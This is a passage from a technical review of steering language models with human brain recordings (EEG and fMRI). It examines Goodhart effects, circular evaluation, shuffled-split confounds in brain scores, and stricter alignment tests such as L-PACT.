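The effect of axis 15 also depends on the layer and the model. In TinyLlama, the adapter's own scores shifted by 0.55 at layer 11 and 0.26 at layer 20, but by −0.85 at layer 4. The sign of an ICA axis is arbitrary, so a reversal can be an artefact of labelling. Andric still found the reversal after aligning the axes, and treats the layer 4 results as secondary. The axis had an effect in Qwen2-0.5B but none in GPT-2 (d = −0.03).

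Failures of this kind are common in steering without brain data. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a comparison of 36 models from 14 families in which steering effects varied substantially. Even within a model, vectors that worked on average still moved 29% to 43% of samples the wrong way in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). The GPT-2 result is therefore little evidence against brain-derived directions in particular, but it does count against the hope that brain data would supply a direction that works in any model.

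### Judging steering by the adapter that supplied the direction

The comparisons between layers and models rely on a circular measure. As with an encoding model, steering along the adapter's own weights raises the adapter's score regardless of how the text changes. For axis k, the score rises by α‖W_k‖, where α is the steering strength and W_k is the axis's row in the adapter's weight matrix W. If W_k has length 3, a strength of 5 adds 15 points even if the output is gibberish. Steering along a random direction can't expose this circularity, because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to W_k and leaves the score almost unchanged.

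The increase is no longer automatic if the unsteered model processes the finished text and the adapter scores those new activations. But any confound the adapter has learned still affects the evaluation. Andric does not specify which activations the adapter scored.

The word-frequency results at layer 11 avoid this circularity because counting how common a text's words are requires no adapter. Measures of nouns or function words are less independent, because part of speech was an input to the atlas. In the main steering results, Andric treats text measures as the primary evidence and uses adapter scores only to check that the intervention worked, but the later section on external validation makes adapter scores the primary criterion and text measures secondary. If text measures are primary, the word-frequency effect in TinyLlama is still supported, but the same effect in Qwen2-0.5B is not,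 because the only evidence for it is adapter scores.

### Reweighting attention with EEG

Brain recordings can also supply a fixed change to a model's attention weights, which determine how much each word's representation draws on the words before it, instead of a direction. In *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, Short, Basart and Erisken (2026) altered these weights in the early layers of Llama-3.2-3B without training the model. They followed InstABoost, a method from *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) that makes a model attend more to its instructions. In place of instructions, they used EEG from people reading, enhancing the contribution of the theta and gamma frequency bands and suppressing that of the alpha band.

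Accuracy on reading comprehension tasks rose by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. The improvement was clearest with EEG averaged over many people and recorded while they read for a specific task. Short and colleagues repeated the experiment with shuffled and misaligned EEG, and concluded that the gains came from the correct timing between brain signal and words. Their outcome measure also avoids the circularity in adapter scores, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the EEG.

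These controls leave open whether brain activity adds anything to simpler properties of the words. The recordings come from ZuCo, a dataset that combines EEG with eye tracking, and readers look longer at long and rare words. Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026) found person-specific EEG directions in the same data but did not steer with them. In *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, they caution that their EEG measures are not fully separate from eye movements. Shuffling the EEG destroys its links to word length and reading time along with any others, so it cannot show which link produced the gain. Attention weights based on reading time alone would be a useful comparison, because the EEG would be unnecessary if they produced the same gain.

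### What fixing the direction prevents

Andric fixed the adapter's weights before generating any text, so no later step could search for unusual activations that the adapter scores too highly, or learn from each round of scoring how to score higher. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem this avoids. It used reinforcement learning to train one steering adapter on a reward, aiming to make a model answer more questions correctly. The reward rose during training, but on 12 held-out tasks the adapter did no better than a random direction of the same size. Although the evaluations were small, the study's fixed directions, including a probe's weights and a difference of averages, didn't produce consistent gains either, but they also didn't produce a rising score that looked like progress.

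A fixed direction can still encode the wrong property. Someone who steered along axis 15 hoping for a more human-like grasp of meaning would get more common words, and a larger α would strengthen that effect. A larger α could also push the activations outside the range in which the adapter was accurate. Both problems can occur without a search because they follow from the direction and the step size.

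The researcher's choices can also bring back some optimization pressure. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports the best accuracy for each type of steering vector across many combinations of layers and strengths. Selecting the best result can cause a regressional Goodhart effect, though the problem is probably minor in Andric's case. The four main axes at three layers in TinyLlama give 12 results, each comparing 600 texts steered up with 600 steered down. If the texts were independent and steering had no effect, the largest d of the 12 would average about 0.1, far below the 0.55 for axis 15 at layer 11. Texts from the same prompt are not independent, so the true average would be somewhat higher than 0.1.

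The usual precaution is to choose the setting on one set of texts and measure its effect on another. Sadeghi and Becker did this when they looked for directions that steer better than a difference of averages. For sentiment, they found one whose effect was 27% to 56% stronger, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when they built the directions from texts that matched the steering prompts.

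## Steering by maximizing similarity to fMRI responses

Andric used brain recordings to find a direction and then kept it fixed. Xiao and colleagues recompute the direction as they steer, so that a model's activations become increasingly similar to a person's fMRI response to the same problem. Their study is a more direct test for Goodhart effects because they optimize neural similarity itself. They hope to improve accuracy at deduction, which they can check against an answer key.

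### The problems and the recordings

The recordings come from a public dataset of adults solving syllogistic and transitive deduction problems in a scanner. Each problem has three premises and a conclusion, and participants pressed one of two buttons to indicate whether the conclusion followed. In a syllogistic problem, the premises might be that all blons are pink, that all pink things are young and that Ken is a blon, and the conclusion might be that Ken is pink. Transitive problems rank imaginary characters by speed, height, age or size.

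Xiao and colleagues used 36 syllogistic and 34 transitive problems. They kept 10 of the 17 participants, dropping six for missing data or accuracy below chance and one whose scan they could not process. Participants averaged 86.4% correct, and none solved every problem. The researchers estimated one fMRI response per problem and kept the most responsive 10% of voxels in regions that earlier studies link to deduction.

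They first computed ordinary brain scores for ten models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models explained a substantial share of the predictable response when syllogistic and transitive problems were pooled, but they did worse within either type alone. Much of the pooled score came from the difference between the two types. Even untrained models scored above zero on the pooled data, probably because the two types are worded differently.

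### From a brain response to a steering direction

Let x stand for a model's activations at one layer after it has read a whole problem, and y for one person's response to that problem, with one number per voxel. The method works as follows:

1. For each person, layer and type of problem, fit a ridge regression that predicts y as Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b is the intercept.
2. Choose a problem that the model got wrong and the person got right.
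3. Compute the gradient of S = Sim(Wx, y) with respect to x, which is the direction of change in x that raises S fastest. Sim is normally cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional.
4. Move x along the gradient, but never farther than ασ from where it started. Here σ is the typical distance of the activations from their average, and α is a limit that the researchers varied from 1 to 10.
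5. After every five moves, run the model with the changed activations. Stop if the answer is now correct, and otherwise continue for up to 200 moves.

The gradient is easiest to read when Sim is the negative squared error, which worked almost as well. It is then proportional to

Wᵀ(y − Wx)

so each voxel pushes x along its own weights, in proportion to the gap between y and Wx.

Ridge regression builds those weights from the activations it is trained on, so the gradient is always a weighted sum of the differences between the model's activations on the 34 or 36 problems and their average. The brain recordings only determine how much each problem counts. The optimizer rescales individual units, so the actual moves follow this sum approximately. The steering should therefore stay close to directions in which the activations already vary, but the steps can be long, since α = 10 allows a move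 ten times the typical distance from the average.

### The dropped intercept

The regression predicts the response as Wx + b, but S compares y with Wx alone. Omitting b can reverse the direction of steering. Suppose there is one unit and one voxel, with W = 2 and b = 3. At x = 1 the full prediction is 5. If the person's response was 4, x should fall to 0.5 to match it. But Wx is only 2, so steering raises x to 2, where Wx equals y. The full prediction is then 7, and its error has grown from 1 to 3.

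With squared error, dropping the intercept adds Wᵀb to the gradient. This term is constant for a given person, layer and type of problem, so it acts like a fixed steering vector added to the part of the gradient that depends on the specific problem. Xiao and colleagues interpret it as a systematic shift between model and human representations, and they dropped the intercept because that corrected more errors.

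They also tested whether the shift alone could explain the result. When they used random signals with the same average as the real recordings, the effect was negligible. But the random signals also replaced the data used to fit W, so this test did not combine the real weights with the shift alone. A sharper test would keep W and b and replace y with the same person's response to a different problem. If that corrected as many errors, the response to the particular problem would add nothing.

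### Errors corrected

Xiao and colleagues steered six models this way, and the procedure corrected every initial error in all six. They counted an error as corrected if steering worked with at least one person's response, which raises the success rate a great deal. If each of eight people's responses worked 30% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would work 94% of the time. For single participants, the success rate combined over the models ranged from 52% to 86%.

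The answers are also binary, so a model that wrongly answers "True" only has to switch to "False", and the search gives it up to 40 chances to do so for each person. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence without a comparison.

Xiao and colleagues used two baselines. In the first, they replaced the fMRI data with random numbers and repeated the whole procedure, including the regression and stopping rule. In the second, they tried as many random directions as brain-derived ones, at a range of step sizes, and counted any success. Steering with the real recordings corrected far more errors than either baseline when the permitted steps were small. Voxels from the deduction regions also worked better than voxels from the language network or the multiple-demand network, a set of regions that respond to many kinds of difficult task.

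The random-signal baseline is the stronger of the two. It uses the same activations, search and pooling over participants, so none of these can explain the whole advantage of the real recordings. But random numbers also lack the correlations between voxels that any real recording has. A scrambled control like that of Moussa and colleagues, here assigning each participant's real responses to the wrong problems, would preserve those correlations. It would show whether the match between problem and response matters.

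This form of steering needs a recorded response to the same problem the model is solving. To steer on new problems, Xiao and colleagues averaged the successful changes in x into one general direction per layer for each type of problem, then searched for the best strength. These directions improved accuracy on new problems with different names and adjectives, whereas random directions changed it little or not at all. The approach also worked on a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering, although the researchers had to average its activations over the whole chain of reasoning because fMRI is too slow to follow individual steps.

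### Training on the brain responses

Xiao and colleagues also built the changes into the models' weights, in two ways. In the first, for each problem that steering corrected, training moves the model's activations toward the point where the answer became correct. It also penalizes any movement on problems the model already answered correctly. The researchers tested six models on new problems, with the premises in every possible order. Average accuracy rose in all eight categories of problem, and rose significantly in seven.

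The second way trains on the answer key and neural similarity together, by minimizing

CE − λ Σ Sim(Wx, y)

CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the model assigns a low probability to the correct answer, and λ sets the weight of the neural term. The sum covers the layers and the problems the model initially got wrong, and averages over the people who got each problem right. Across ten models, this combined training beat training on the answer key alone by an average of 2.2 percentage points, with gains of 0.5 to 6.4 for individual models.

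Brain data account for only part of this gain. Replacing the recordings with random signals still improved on the answer key alone, though by significantly less. The researchers also had ways to tune the combined version that the version without brain data lacked. For two models they chose squared error over cosine similarity because it performed slightly better, and they started one of those two from a version that had already gone through the first kind of training. For three other models they left out participants whose responses had corrected few errors.

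The gains carried over to types of reasoning absent from the recordings, including arguments of the form "if P then Q" and FOLIO, a set of logic questions in more natural language. The largest difference was in Mistral-7B, which reached 83.7% on the "if P then Q" problems, compared with 70.5% after training on the answer key alone. Both figures are the best of five runs, so they are a poorer guide to a typical run than an average would be. Mistral-7B's advantage persisted when the researchers added up to 192 problems that had answers but no recordings.

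There is little sign that training toward a narrow target damaged the models' other skills. Xiao and colleagues tested the models on four standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. None of the ten models with combined training scored more than 1.4 points below its original version on any benchmark.

### Similarity rose but the brain score did not

Both kinds of training greatly increased S, the similarity Xiao and colleagues set out to increase, whereas training on the answer key alone hardly changed it. The standard brain score neither rose nor fell consistently.

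Part of the explanation is that S compares the pattern across voxels for a single problem, while a brain score compares each voxel's responses across many problems. A shift that is the same for every problem can therefore raise S on all of them without changing the brain score. Training also raised S only on problems the model had got wrong, while the brain score covers all problems.

Xiao and colleagues argue that guidance from brain signals and overall alignment with the brain need not increase together. People make mistakes, so a model that matched a typical participant everywhere would copy that person's nine or ten errors in 70 problems. They also cite *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024), which found that optimizing similarity scores can make them high without capturing the information a task requires.

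This is a good defence of the method as a way to improve accuracy. S and accuracy rose together, so the training results show no Goodhart effect if accuracy is the goal. The defence is weaker if the goal is a model that works more like a human brain. The trained models were no more brain-like by the standard measure, but anyone who tracked only S would have concluded that they were. The researchers also didn't test whether the models had come to behave more like people, for example by making mistakes on the problems that people find hard.

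### Where more steering made answers worse

Accuracy under the general direction typically rose at moderate strengths and fell when steering was too strong. Xiao and colleagues attribute the fall to "over intervention". It resembles an extremal Goodhart effect, but they plotted accuracy against steering strength, not similarity, so their results don't show whether similarity kept rising as accuracy fell. They could not have computed the similarity S for the new problems because nobody had solved those problems in a scanner.

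S might not have kept rising as the steering strength increased. S compares y with W(x + γd), where d is the general direction and γ is its strength. As γ grows, W(x + γd) points increasingly along Wd, so its cosine similarity to y levels off. Accuracy may therefore have fallen while similarity was flat. Measuring both on the original 70 problems at each strength could settle this.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence of harm. Xiao and colleagues applied the problem-specific steering, with up to 50 moves, to answers that were already correct. The table shows the average share of these answers that became wrong.

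| Largest permitted move (α) | Correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 23.6% |
| 5 | 32.0% |
| 10 | 37.6% |

In these cases, the steering was still pushing toward greater neural similarity, and answers got worse more often as it pushed farther. This is an observed failure of neural similarity as a target, although the experiment had no random-signal baseline to show how many answers would have changed anyway.

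Xiao and colleagues draw no conclusion from these rates. They picture a boundary between "True" and "False" in the space of activations. When the model and the person are both right, both lie on the correct side, but the person may lie closer to the boundary, in which case moving the model toward the person weakens a correct answer. When the model is wrong and the person is right, the same kind of move should carry the model across the boundary to the correct side. They regard only this second case as informative about whether models and people share a representation, because a correct answer can also turn wrong simply because steering has disrupted the model.

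When there are only two answers, disruption can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the argument depends on the baselines. Steering corrected wrong answers more often than it made correct ones wrong. This could be because the recordings steered the model toward the truth, but it could also be because a model is often less certain when it is wrong. Its wrong answers may lie nearer the decision boundary, where steering in almost any direction could change them.

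These rates affect whether the method is useful in practice. If a hypothetical model got 80 of 100 problems right, and steering at the widest range corrected 70% of its errors but spoiled 37.6% of its correct answers, it would gain 14 problems and lose about 30, so its accuracy would fall to roughly 64%. Steering would help in this example only if there were a way to identify the wrong answers first.

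### What the answer key contributes

The researchers used the answer key as the independent measure that early stopping requires. It determined which problems they steered, and they stopped the search as soon as the model's answer was right. This stopping rule also determined which changes went into the general direction, and therefore the target of the first kind of training. The researchers used neural similarity to propose changes but never had to rely on it to judge whether those changes had helped. During training, they also kept the version of each model that was most accurate on separate validation problems. These safeguards are sensible, but because of them the study does not show what happens when a researcher maximizes neural similarity with no other check on the result.

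A user without an answer key would have to predict the model's errors. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports the same trade-off in steering without brain data, where interventions that corrected wrong reasoning also made some correct answers wrong. To limit this, the paper uses a classifier to predict failures from the model's early activations, and steers only when it predicts one. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the classifier ranked a failure as riskier than a success about 83% of the time, so it would reduce the damage but not eliminate it.

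The recordings may also encode the answer through the finger movement used to give it. *A neuroimaging dataset of deductive reasoning in school-aged children* (Lytle, Prado and Booth, 2020) describes the same tasks in a parallel study of children, who held a right-handed button box and pressed one button for a valid conclusion and another for an invalid one. If the adults answered the same way, they made a different finger movement for each answer. Xiao and colleagues steered the model only toward recordings of people who had answered correctly, so the movement would always have matched the answer they wanted from the model.

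Several analysis choices could have let this signal through. The deduction regions include the precentral gyrus, which contains the primary motor cortex. The researchers selected voxels that were more active between the conclusion and the button press than during the reading of the premises. The software that estimated the responses grouped the trials partly by whether the conclusion was true, then tuned its noise removal to make responses within a group consistent. If W learned the difference between the two movements, steering toward y would amount to steering toward the correct button. The deduction regions gave better results than the language network, which would fit this explanation as well as one based on reasoning.

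One control is evidence against the idea that the fMRI responses help by carrying a hidden copy of the correct answer. In the combined training, Xiao and colleagues replaced the responses with a simple code for the correct answer. The code did no better than random signals and sometimes made training on the answer key worse, so the recordings contributed something that the code did not. But the training already included the answer key, so a second copy of the same information could add little. The researchers report no such control for steering, where the neural term is used alone and a hidden copy of the answer could have a much larger effect.

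Another useful comparison would be with steering vectors made from the answer key. *COMPASS* (2026) uses the difference between a model's average activations on problems it answered correctly and on problems it got wrong, in selected parts of the model. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) also considers a vector that researchers optimize directly while the model's weights stay fixed. That method doesn't depend on a theory of where a good direction comes from, so it gives an idea of how much any added vector could achieve. Xiao and colleagues could fit both kinds of vector to the same 70 problems and compare them with their general direction. If the vectors did equally well, fMRI data would be unnecessary for this purpose.

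It would also help to know whether steering improves the models' reasoning or only corrects a bias toward one answer. A hypothetical model that answers "True" too readily might get 95 of 100 true conclusions right but only 45 of 100 false ones, for an accuracy of 70%. If a push toward "False" changed these figures to 80 and 75, accuracy would rise to 77.5%. But under the usual account of such judgements, in which evidence is normally distributed and the answer depends on whether it passes a threshold, the model's ability to tell true from false would be the same as before.

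Moving a threshold could have raised accuracy even though the test problems contained equal numbers of true and false conclusions. The results by category combine the true and false conclusions, so they cannot show whether this happened. Xiao and colleagues' plots show the activations for true and false conclusions lying farther apart after training, which suggests that the training did more than move a threshold. Separate accuracy figures for true and false conclusions would be more convincing.

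### A second dataset

Xiao and colleagues repeated the work with data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. Participants saw two pairs of images. The top pair differed in either shape or texture, and participants judged whether the bottom pair differed in the same way. The researchers randomly selected 20 of the more than a thousand participants and gave five language models written descriptions of the images.

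Steering corrected about 80% of the models' errors, again well above both baselines. The general direction also worked on new problems, and adding the recordings to answer-key training improved results further. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to the change from pictures to text. Since the people and the models received the problems in different forms, similar wording cannot easily explain the result.

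The second dataset makes it less likely that the first result, from 10 people and 70 problems, was a fluke. Doubts about the answer key remain, because the procedure again selected errors and stopped at the correct answer, and participants again responded by pressing a button. For the combined training, the researchers also chose the 10 participants whose responses had worked best in steering, and used only the recordings for questions that steering could correct. The study appeared as a preprint in June 2026, and no other group seems to have published a replication or detailed critique yet.

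## What a high brain score does and does not show

Xiao and colleagues' training raised their similarity measure S but not the standard brain score. Even a higher brain score would not have been conclusive evidence that the model processed language more like the brain does, because an encoding model can use anything in the activations that varies with the recording, including properties of the text that have little to do with understanding it.

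### How a model can earn a score

Sentence length is a simple example. The neural response to a sentence depends partly on its length, which can be predicted from a language model's activations even before training. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) explain that a function in the first layer of GPT2-XL gives the activations a positive average even when the weights are random. They added up the activations of all the words in each sentence to get one list of numbers per sentence. If each word adds about 0.1 to a unit, an 8-word sentence totals about 0.8 and a 16-word sentence about 1.6, so an encoding model can estimate the length from the total.

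Position has a similar effect. GPT2-XL adds a vector specific to each position in the text, so sentences at the same place in different passages have similar activations. The brain's response also changes with position. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding of position-related signals in the first 100 seconds of a story. Word rate and word frequency can also affect both the recordings and the activations. Andric's regression received word frequency as an input.

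The number of units matters as well. One layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600, while the two experiments in a widely used fMRI dataset have only 384 and 243 sentences. The ridge penalty and held-out data limit overfitting, but with so many units to combine, an encoding model may predict a neural response well from a language model that works quite differently from the brain. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* examined this flexibility in 20 vision models, using 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgements. The researchers had one model at a time generate artificial judgements, fitted all 20 models to them, and found that the model that had generated them did not always fit best.

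### How a shuffled split inflates a score

Recordings made close together in time resemble each other, partly because the signal drifts slowly for reasons unrelated to the text. This drift can affect a brain score, depending on how the researcher splits the data into training and test sets.

Suppose someone reads passages of four sentences each, and the text has no effect on a voxel's response. A quarter of the response's variance is drift, which is constant within a passage but differs between passages, and the rest is noise. In a shuffled split, the researcher assigns sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence will often have neighbours from its own passage in the training set. If all three neighbours are there, a model that encodes only which passage a sentence came from can use the average of their responses as its prediction.

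With a drift variance of 1 and a noise variance of 3, the response has a variance of 4 and the prediction a variance of 1 + 3/3 = 2. They have only the drift in common, so their correlation is

1/√(2 × 4) ≈ 0.35

This correlation is higher than many genuine brain scores. In a contiguous split, the researcher holds out whole passages, so the model has no neighbours to copy and its expected correlation is zero.

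A shuffled split can raise a language model's brain score because the model's activations are similar for sentences on the same topic. To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contain no information about language. Sentences in the same passage have similar values, and sentences in different passages have unrelated ones. With shuffled splits, these features predicted the fMRI responses better than GPT2-XL did in both of the dataset's experiments. They also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

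Shuffling also changed which layers appeared most brain-like. Early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, but middle layers scored best with contiguous ones. Scores from the two kinds of split were negatively correlated across layers (−0.93 and −0.76), so a researcher who used shuffled splits to choose a layer for steering would tend to choose a poor one.

An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, which used shuffled splits, found that models better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores. Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the study's three datasets with contiguous splits and found no significant correlation between next-word prediction and brain score among the 34 models that take context into account. This weakens one reason for treating the brain score as a sign of a more general skill.

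Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found shuffled splits in only one. Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agrees with their criticism of shuffling but points out that the link with next-word prediction has appeared in larger datasets, including one with fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95. Nastase suspects that some of the failures arose because the three datasets have an unusual design, using short passages and isolated sentences.

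### What simple features account for

With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL still predicted the fMRI responses to the passages better than chance. Feghhi and colleagues then measured how much of this predictive power simpler features accounted for. For example, if the simple features explain 3% of the variance, GPT2-XL also explains 3%, and the two together explain 3.6%, then GPT2-XL adds 0.6 points. That is 20% of its own 3%, and the simple features account for the other 80%. The table shows the actual results for the two experiments, and each row adds features to those in the rows above it.

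| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + word embeddings that ignore context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

For an untrained GPT2-XL, length and position alone accounted for 98.4% and 100%. Some researchers had taken the surprisingly high scores of untrained models as a sign that their design is itself brain-like. This result removes much of the support for that idea.

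Hadidi and colleagues obtained similar results on all three datasets with a slightly different set of features. Position and word rate, plus context-free word embeddings for the passages, accounted for more than 80% of what the trained GPT2-XL explained. In the passage data, adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved prediction in only about 3.4% of voxels. The main results also held for three other language models.

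The results cast doubt on the idea that the score mainly reflects how a model combines words into larger meanings. These percentages don't mean that 80% or 90% of the score is spurious, because word embeddings capture the meanings of individual words, which people certainly process. Position may also reflect the processing of meaning. In one of the datasets, recorded from electrodes placed on the brain, activity rises over the course of a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. Hadidi and colleagues say they can't tell whether position is a proxy for that process or matters in itself.

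The small size of the datasets is another limit. GPT2-XL explained only 3.2% and 3.7% of the variance in held-out responses in the two fMRI experiments, which makes it hard to distinguish simple features from complex ones. Feghhi and colleagues note that the gap between them might be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

Steering with an encoding model fitted to such data could make the activations resemble those of a longer sentence, or one later in a passage. This failure is a prediction, and the experiments on finished models show only that the conditions for it exist.

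### Effects that survive stricter controls

There is also evidence that brain scores reflect more than these confounds. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared 19 language models with three models of similar design trained on proteins instead of text, using fMRI responses from six people reading 243 sentences. Only the language models predicted the responses. The result held after Parra reduced each person's recordings from about 200,000 dimensions to 50, so the number of voxels can't explain it.

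A protein model can't recognize the topic of a sentence, however, so it also can't tell which passage a sentence came from. Its failure to match brain responses is evidence for the role of meaning only if the researcher keeps whole passages out of the training data. Parra also found that brain scores fell by as much as 0.4 when the models lost information about word position. Parra takes this to show that sentence structure matters, but the scores may have fallen because the models lost a cue to sentence length.

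A study of vision provides better evidence that context matters. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* used language models to represent captions of images and compared these representations with people's brain responses to the same images. In every region tested, the representation of a whole caption matched the responses better than the average of its words' individual representations. Since both versions contained the same words, the gain must come from how the model combined them.

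Even a robust score may reveal little about the underlying computation. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predict fMRI responses to stories in Mandarin, English and French. If the match came from predicting upcoming words or from compressing information, measures of those processes should rise and fall with the brain score across a model's layers, but neither did. Antonello (2026), in *Language Models*, points out more generally that encoding models are correlational and can't establish causes without further experiments.

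### L-PACT's four gates

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes a much stricter standard, called L-PACT. A model must pass four tests, or gates, before Jia would describe it as aligned with the brain:

1. **Prediction.** The model's activations predict held-out responses better than simple nuisance features do, and better than the best of several control versions.
2. **Relations.** Each recording site in the brain resembles some sites more than others. The model's pattern of similarity to the same sites has to match this pattern more closely than the controls do.
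3. **Mechanism.** Removing one ingredient from the activations, such as how surprising each word is, worsens the prediction of matching responses more than that of others.
4. **Reliability.** The model's advantage over the controls remains when Jia divides it by a measure of how well brain recordings agree with one another.

The second gate follows an idea that *Only Brains Align with Brains* develops for vision models. Some controls are random features with the same number of dimensions or the same slow drift as the real features. Others are damaged versions of the model's own activations, such as activations shifted in time or taken from text with its words reordered.

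Jia applied the gates to six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, using three datasets of brain responses to natural speech. Of 414 comparisons at the first gate, 35 had a positive raw correlation and 196 beat the nuisance features, but none also beat the best control. Jia then combined the evidence from all four gates into 146 rows, and no row passed any gate.

To check that the gates could be passed, Jia planted an artificial signal in simulated data, and the signal passed all four. With real data, Jia used one brain recording in place of the model. In the Brain Treebank dataset, recordings from one run passed a version of the second gate when compared with another run. In a second dataset, of people listening to a podcast, one person's recordings did not pass when compared with another person's. A model that failed on the podcast data might therefore be no less brain-like than another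 person.

The study's negative result is weaker than "none of 146" sounds, for several reasons. Most published studies find positive brain scores, but over 90% of Jia's raw correlations at the first gate were zero or negative. At least 161 of the 196 comparisons that beat the nuisance features did so without a positive correlation, so both predictions were poor. For most of the data, there was therefore no apparent success that the controls could account for. The study also relied on recordings that had already been processed, which Jia lists as a limitation.

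The rows are also far from independent, because 134 of the 146 come from MEG-MASC, a set of MEG recordings. Only one of MEG-MASC's recording runs was suitable for the second gate. Jia warns that few independent recordings remain for judging the models once all the requirements are met.

The rules are demanding. A model has to beat the best of eight controls, and the best of eight noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. If a model and its eight controls were equally good, the model would come first only one time in nine. Jia found that no row passed every gate even after leaving out any one type of control. But a strong result elsewhere can't make up for one failure, and passing the third gate required passing the first. No model had passed the first, so all 4,320 comparisons at the third gate failed, even though removing an ingredient had worsened the prediction in 2,710 of them.

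Jia's study gives good reasons to distrust a positive raw score, but it is weak evidence that language models have nothing in common with the brain. Jia doesn't claim that the two are unrelated, and acknowledges that strict controls can absorb some real language-related signal.

### Turning noise into a high score

All of these studies examine models that nobody had optimized for the score. Cloos and colleagues instead optimized for similarity directly, starting with random numbers and repeatedly adjusting them to better match recordings from monkeys' brains. As the score rose, they checked whether a simple decoder could recover what the monkey was seeing or doing. In two of the five datasets, for example, the monkey saw moving coloured dots and had to judge either their colour or their motion, and the decoder had to identify which of the two the monkey had to judge.

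They compared six similarity measures:

- **Linear regression** predicts the recordings from the artificial data, as an encoding model does.
- **Ridge regression** adds the ridge penalty and tests the fit on held-out conditions.
- **Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares which pairs of samples resemble each other in each dataset.
- **Angular CKA** converts CKA into an angle and rescales it to run from 0 to 1.
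- **Normalized Bures similarity (NBS)** rotates one dataset to match the other as well as possible, without stretching it, and measures how well they then agree.
- **Angular Procrustes** is the same comparison as NBS, converted into an angle and rescaled.

Cloos and colleagues defined a good score as one at which the decoder recovered 90% of the task information in the real recordings. For one of the moving-dot datasets, this threshold ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With angular Procrustes, a score of 0.5 was enough in that dataset, but the other moving-dot dataset required 0.8.

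In this second dataset, CKA and ordinary linear regression came close to their maximum of 1 while the decoder recovered less from the optimized data than it could from the real recordings. The same happened with ridge regression, the measure closest to a normal brain score, at some penalty strengths. A nearly perfect score therefore did not guarantee that the optimized data contained the information the monkey needed for the task.

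The explanation lies in how the measures weigh different parts of the recordings. Principal component analysis divides a dataset into separate patterns of activity, ordered by how much variance each explains. Suppose one of these patterns, number k, is replaced by noise with the same variance. If λᵢ is the variance of pattern i, the similarity to the original data becomes approximately

CKA ≈ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

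NBS ≈ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ

For example, suppose a dataset has two patterns with variances of 9 and 1, and the smaller one carries all the task information. Replacing the smaller pattern with noise lowers CKA only to 81/82, or about 0.99, while NBS falls to 0.9 and angular Procrustes to 0.71. Someone who used CKA as the target could therefore lose all the task information with almost no drop in the score.

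The optimized data acquired the patterns in an order that depended mostly on these variances. When Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variances, the order was much the same. A high-variance pattern therefore raises the score early, whatever it represents. In language recordings, such a pattern might reflect drift or sentence position, while information about what a person wants might lie in patterns with much lower variance.

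The experiment is the most direct test of a similarity score as a target, but its relevance to steering has limits. The recordings came from monkeys doing visual and movement tasks. The optimizer could change every number freely, whereas steering a language model changes activations that the rest of the model must still be able to use. When the optimized data failed, it encoded too little information about the task, which differs from the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models. In some cases the optimized data encoded the task better than the recordings did, for reasons that Cloos and colleagues could not identify.

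They also optimized pairs of measures together to see which combinations of scores were possible. In the second moving-dot dataset, an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 guaranteed a linear regression score at least as high, but a regression score of 0.9 could occur with a wide range of angular Procrustes scores. A researcher who steers toward a regression-based target could therefore use angular Procrustes as a partial check, as long as they leave it out of the optimization.

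### Has optimizing brain scores already gone wrong?

Feather and colleagues argue that Goodhart's law has not been a problem for brain scores so far. They are defending the NeuroAI Turing Test, their proposed standard for brain-like models. To pass, a model must behave like a person or animal, and its activations must be as similar to each brain as the brains are to each other. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of brains, then between the model and every brain, and tests whether the two sets of distances differ.

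This comparison is easier to pass when the sample is small. With three people, there are only three model-to-brain distances and three brain-to-brain distances. Even if every model-to-brain distance is larger than every brain-to-brain distance, a standard two-sided rank test gives p = 0.1, which is not significant at the usual level. Feather and colleagues therefore also require that the model's distances not be systematically larger. They acknowledge that poor data can let too many models pass.

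Feather and colleagues' main reply to the Goodhart objection draws on the history of benchmark scores. If researchers had been gaming the benchmarks, scores should have risen steadily, but in many areas they have levelled off or fallen. The largest gains came from general advances in AI, such as deeper networks for recognizing images and new ways of learning without labels. Feather and colleagues add that different measures have usually led to similar conclusions about which kinds of model match the brain best, and that many models still match a brain less closely than brains match each other.

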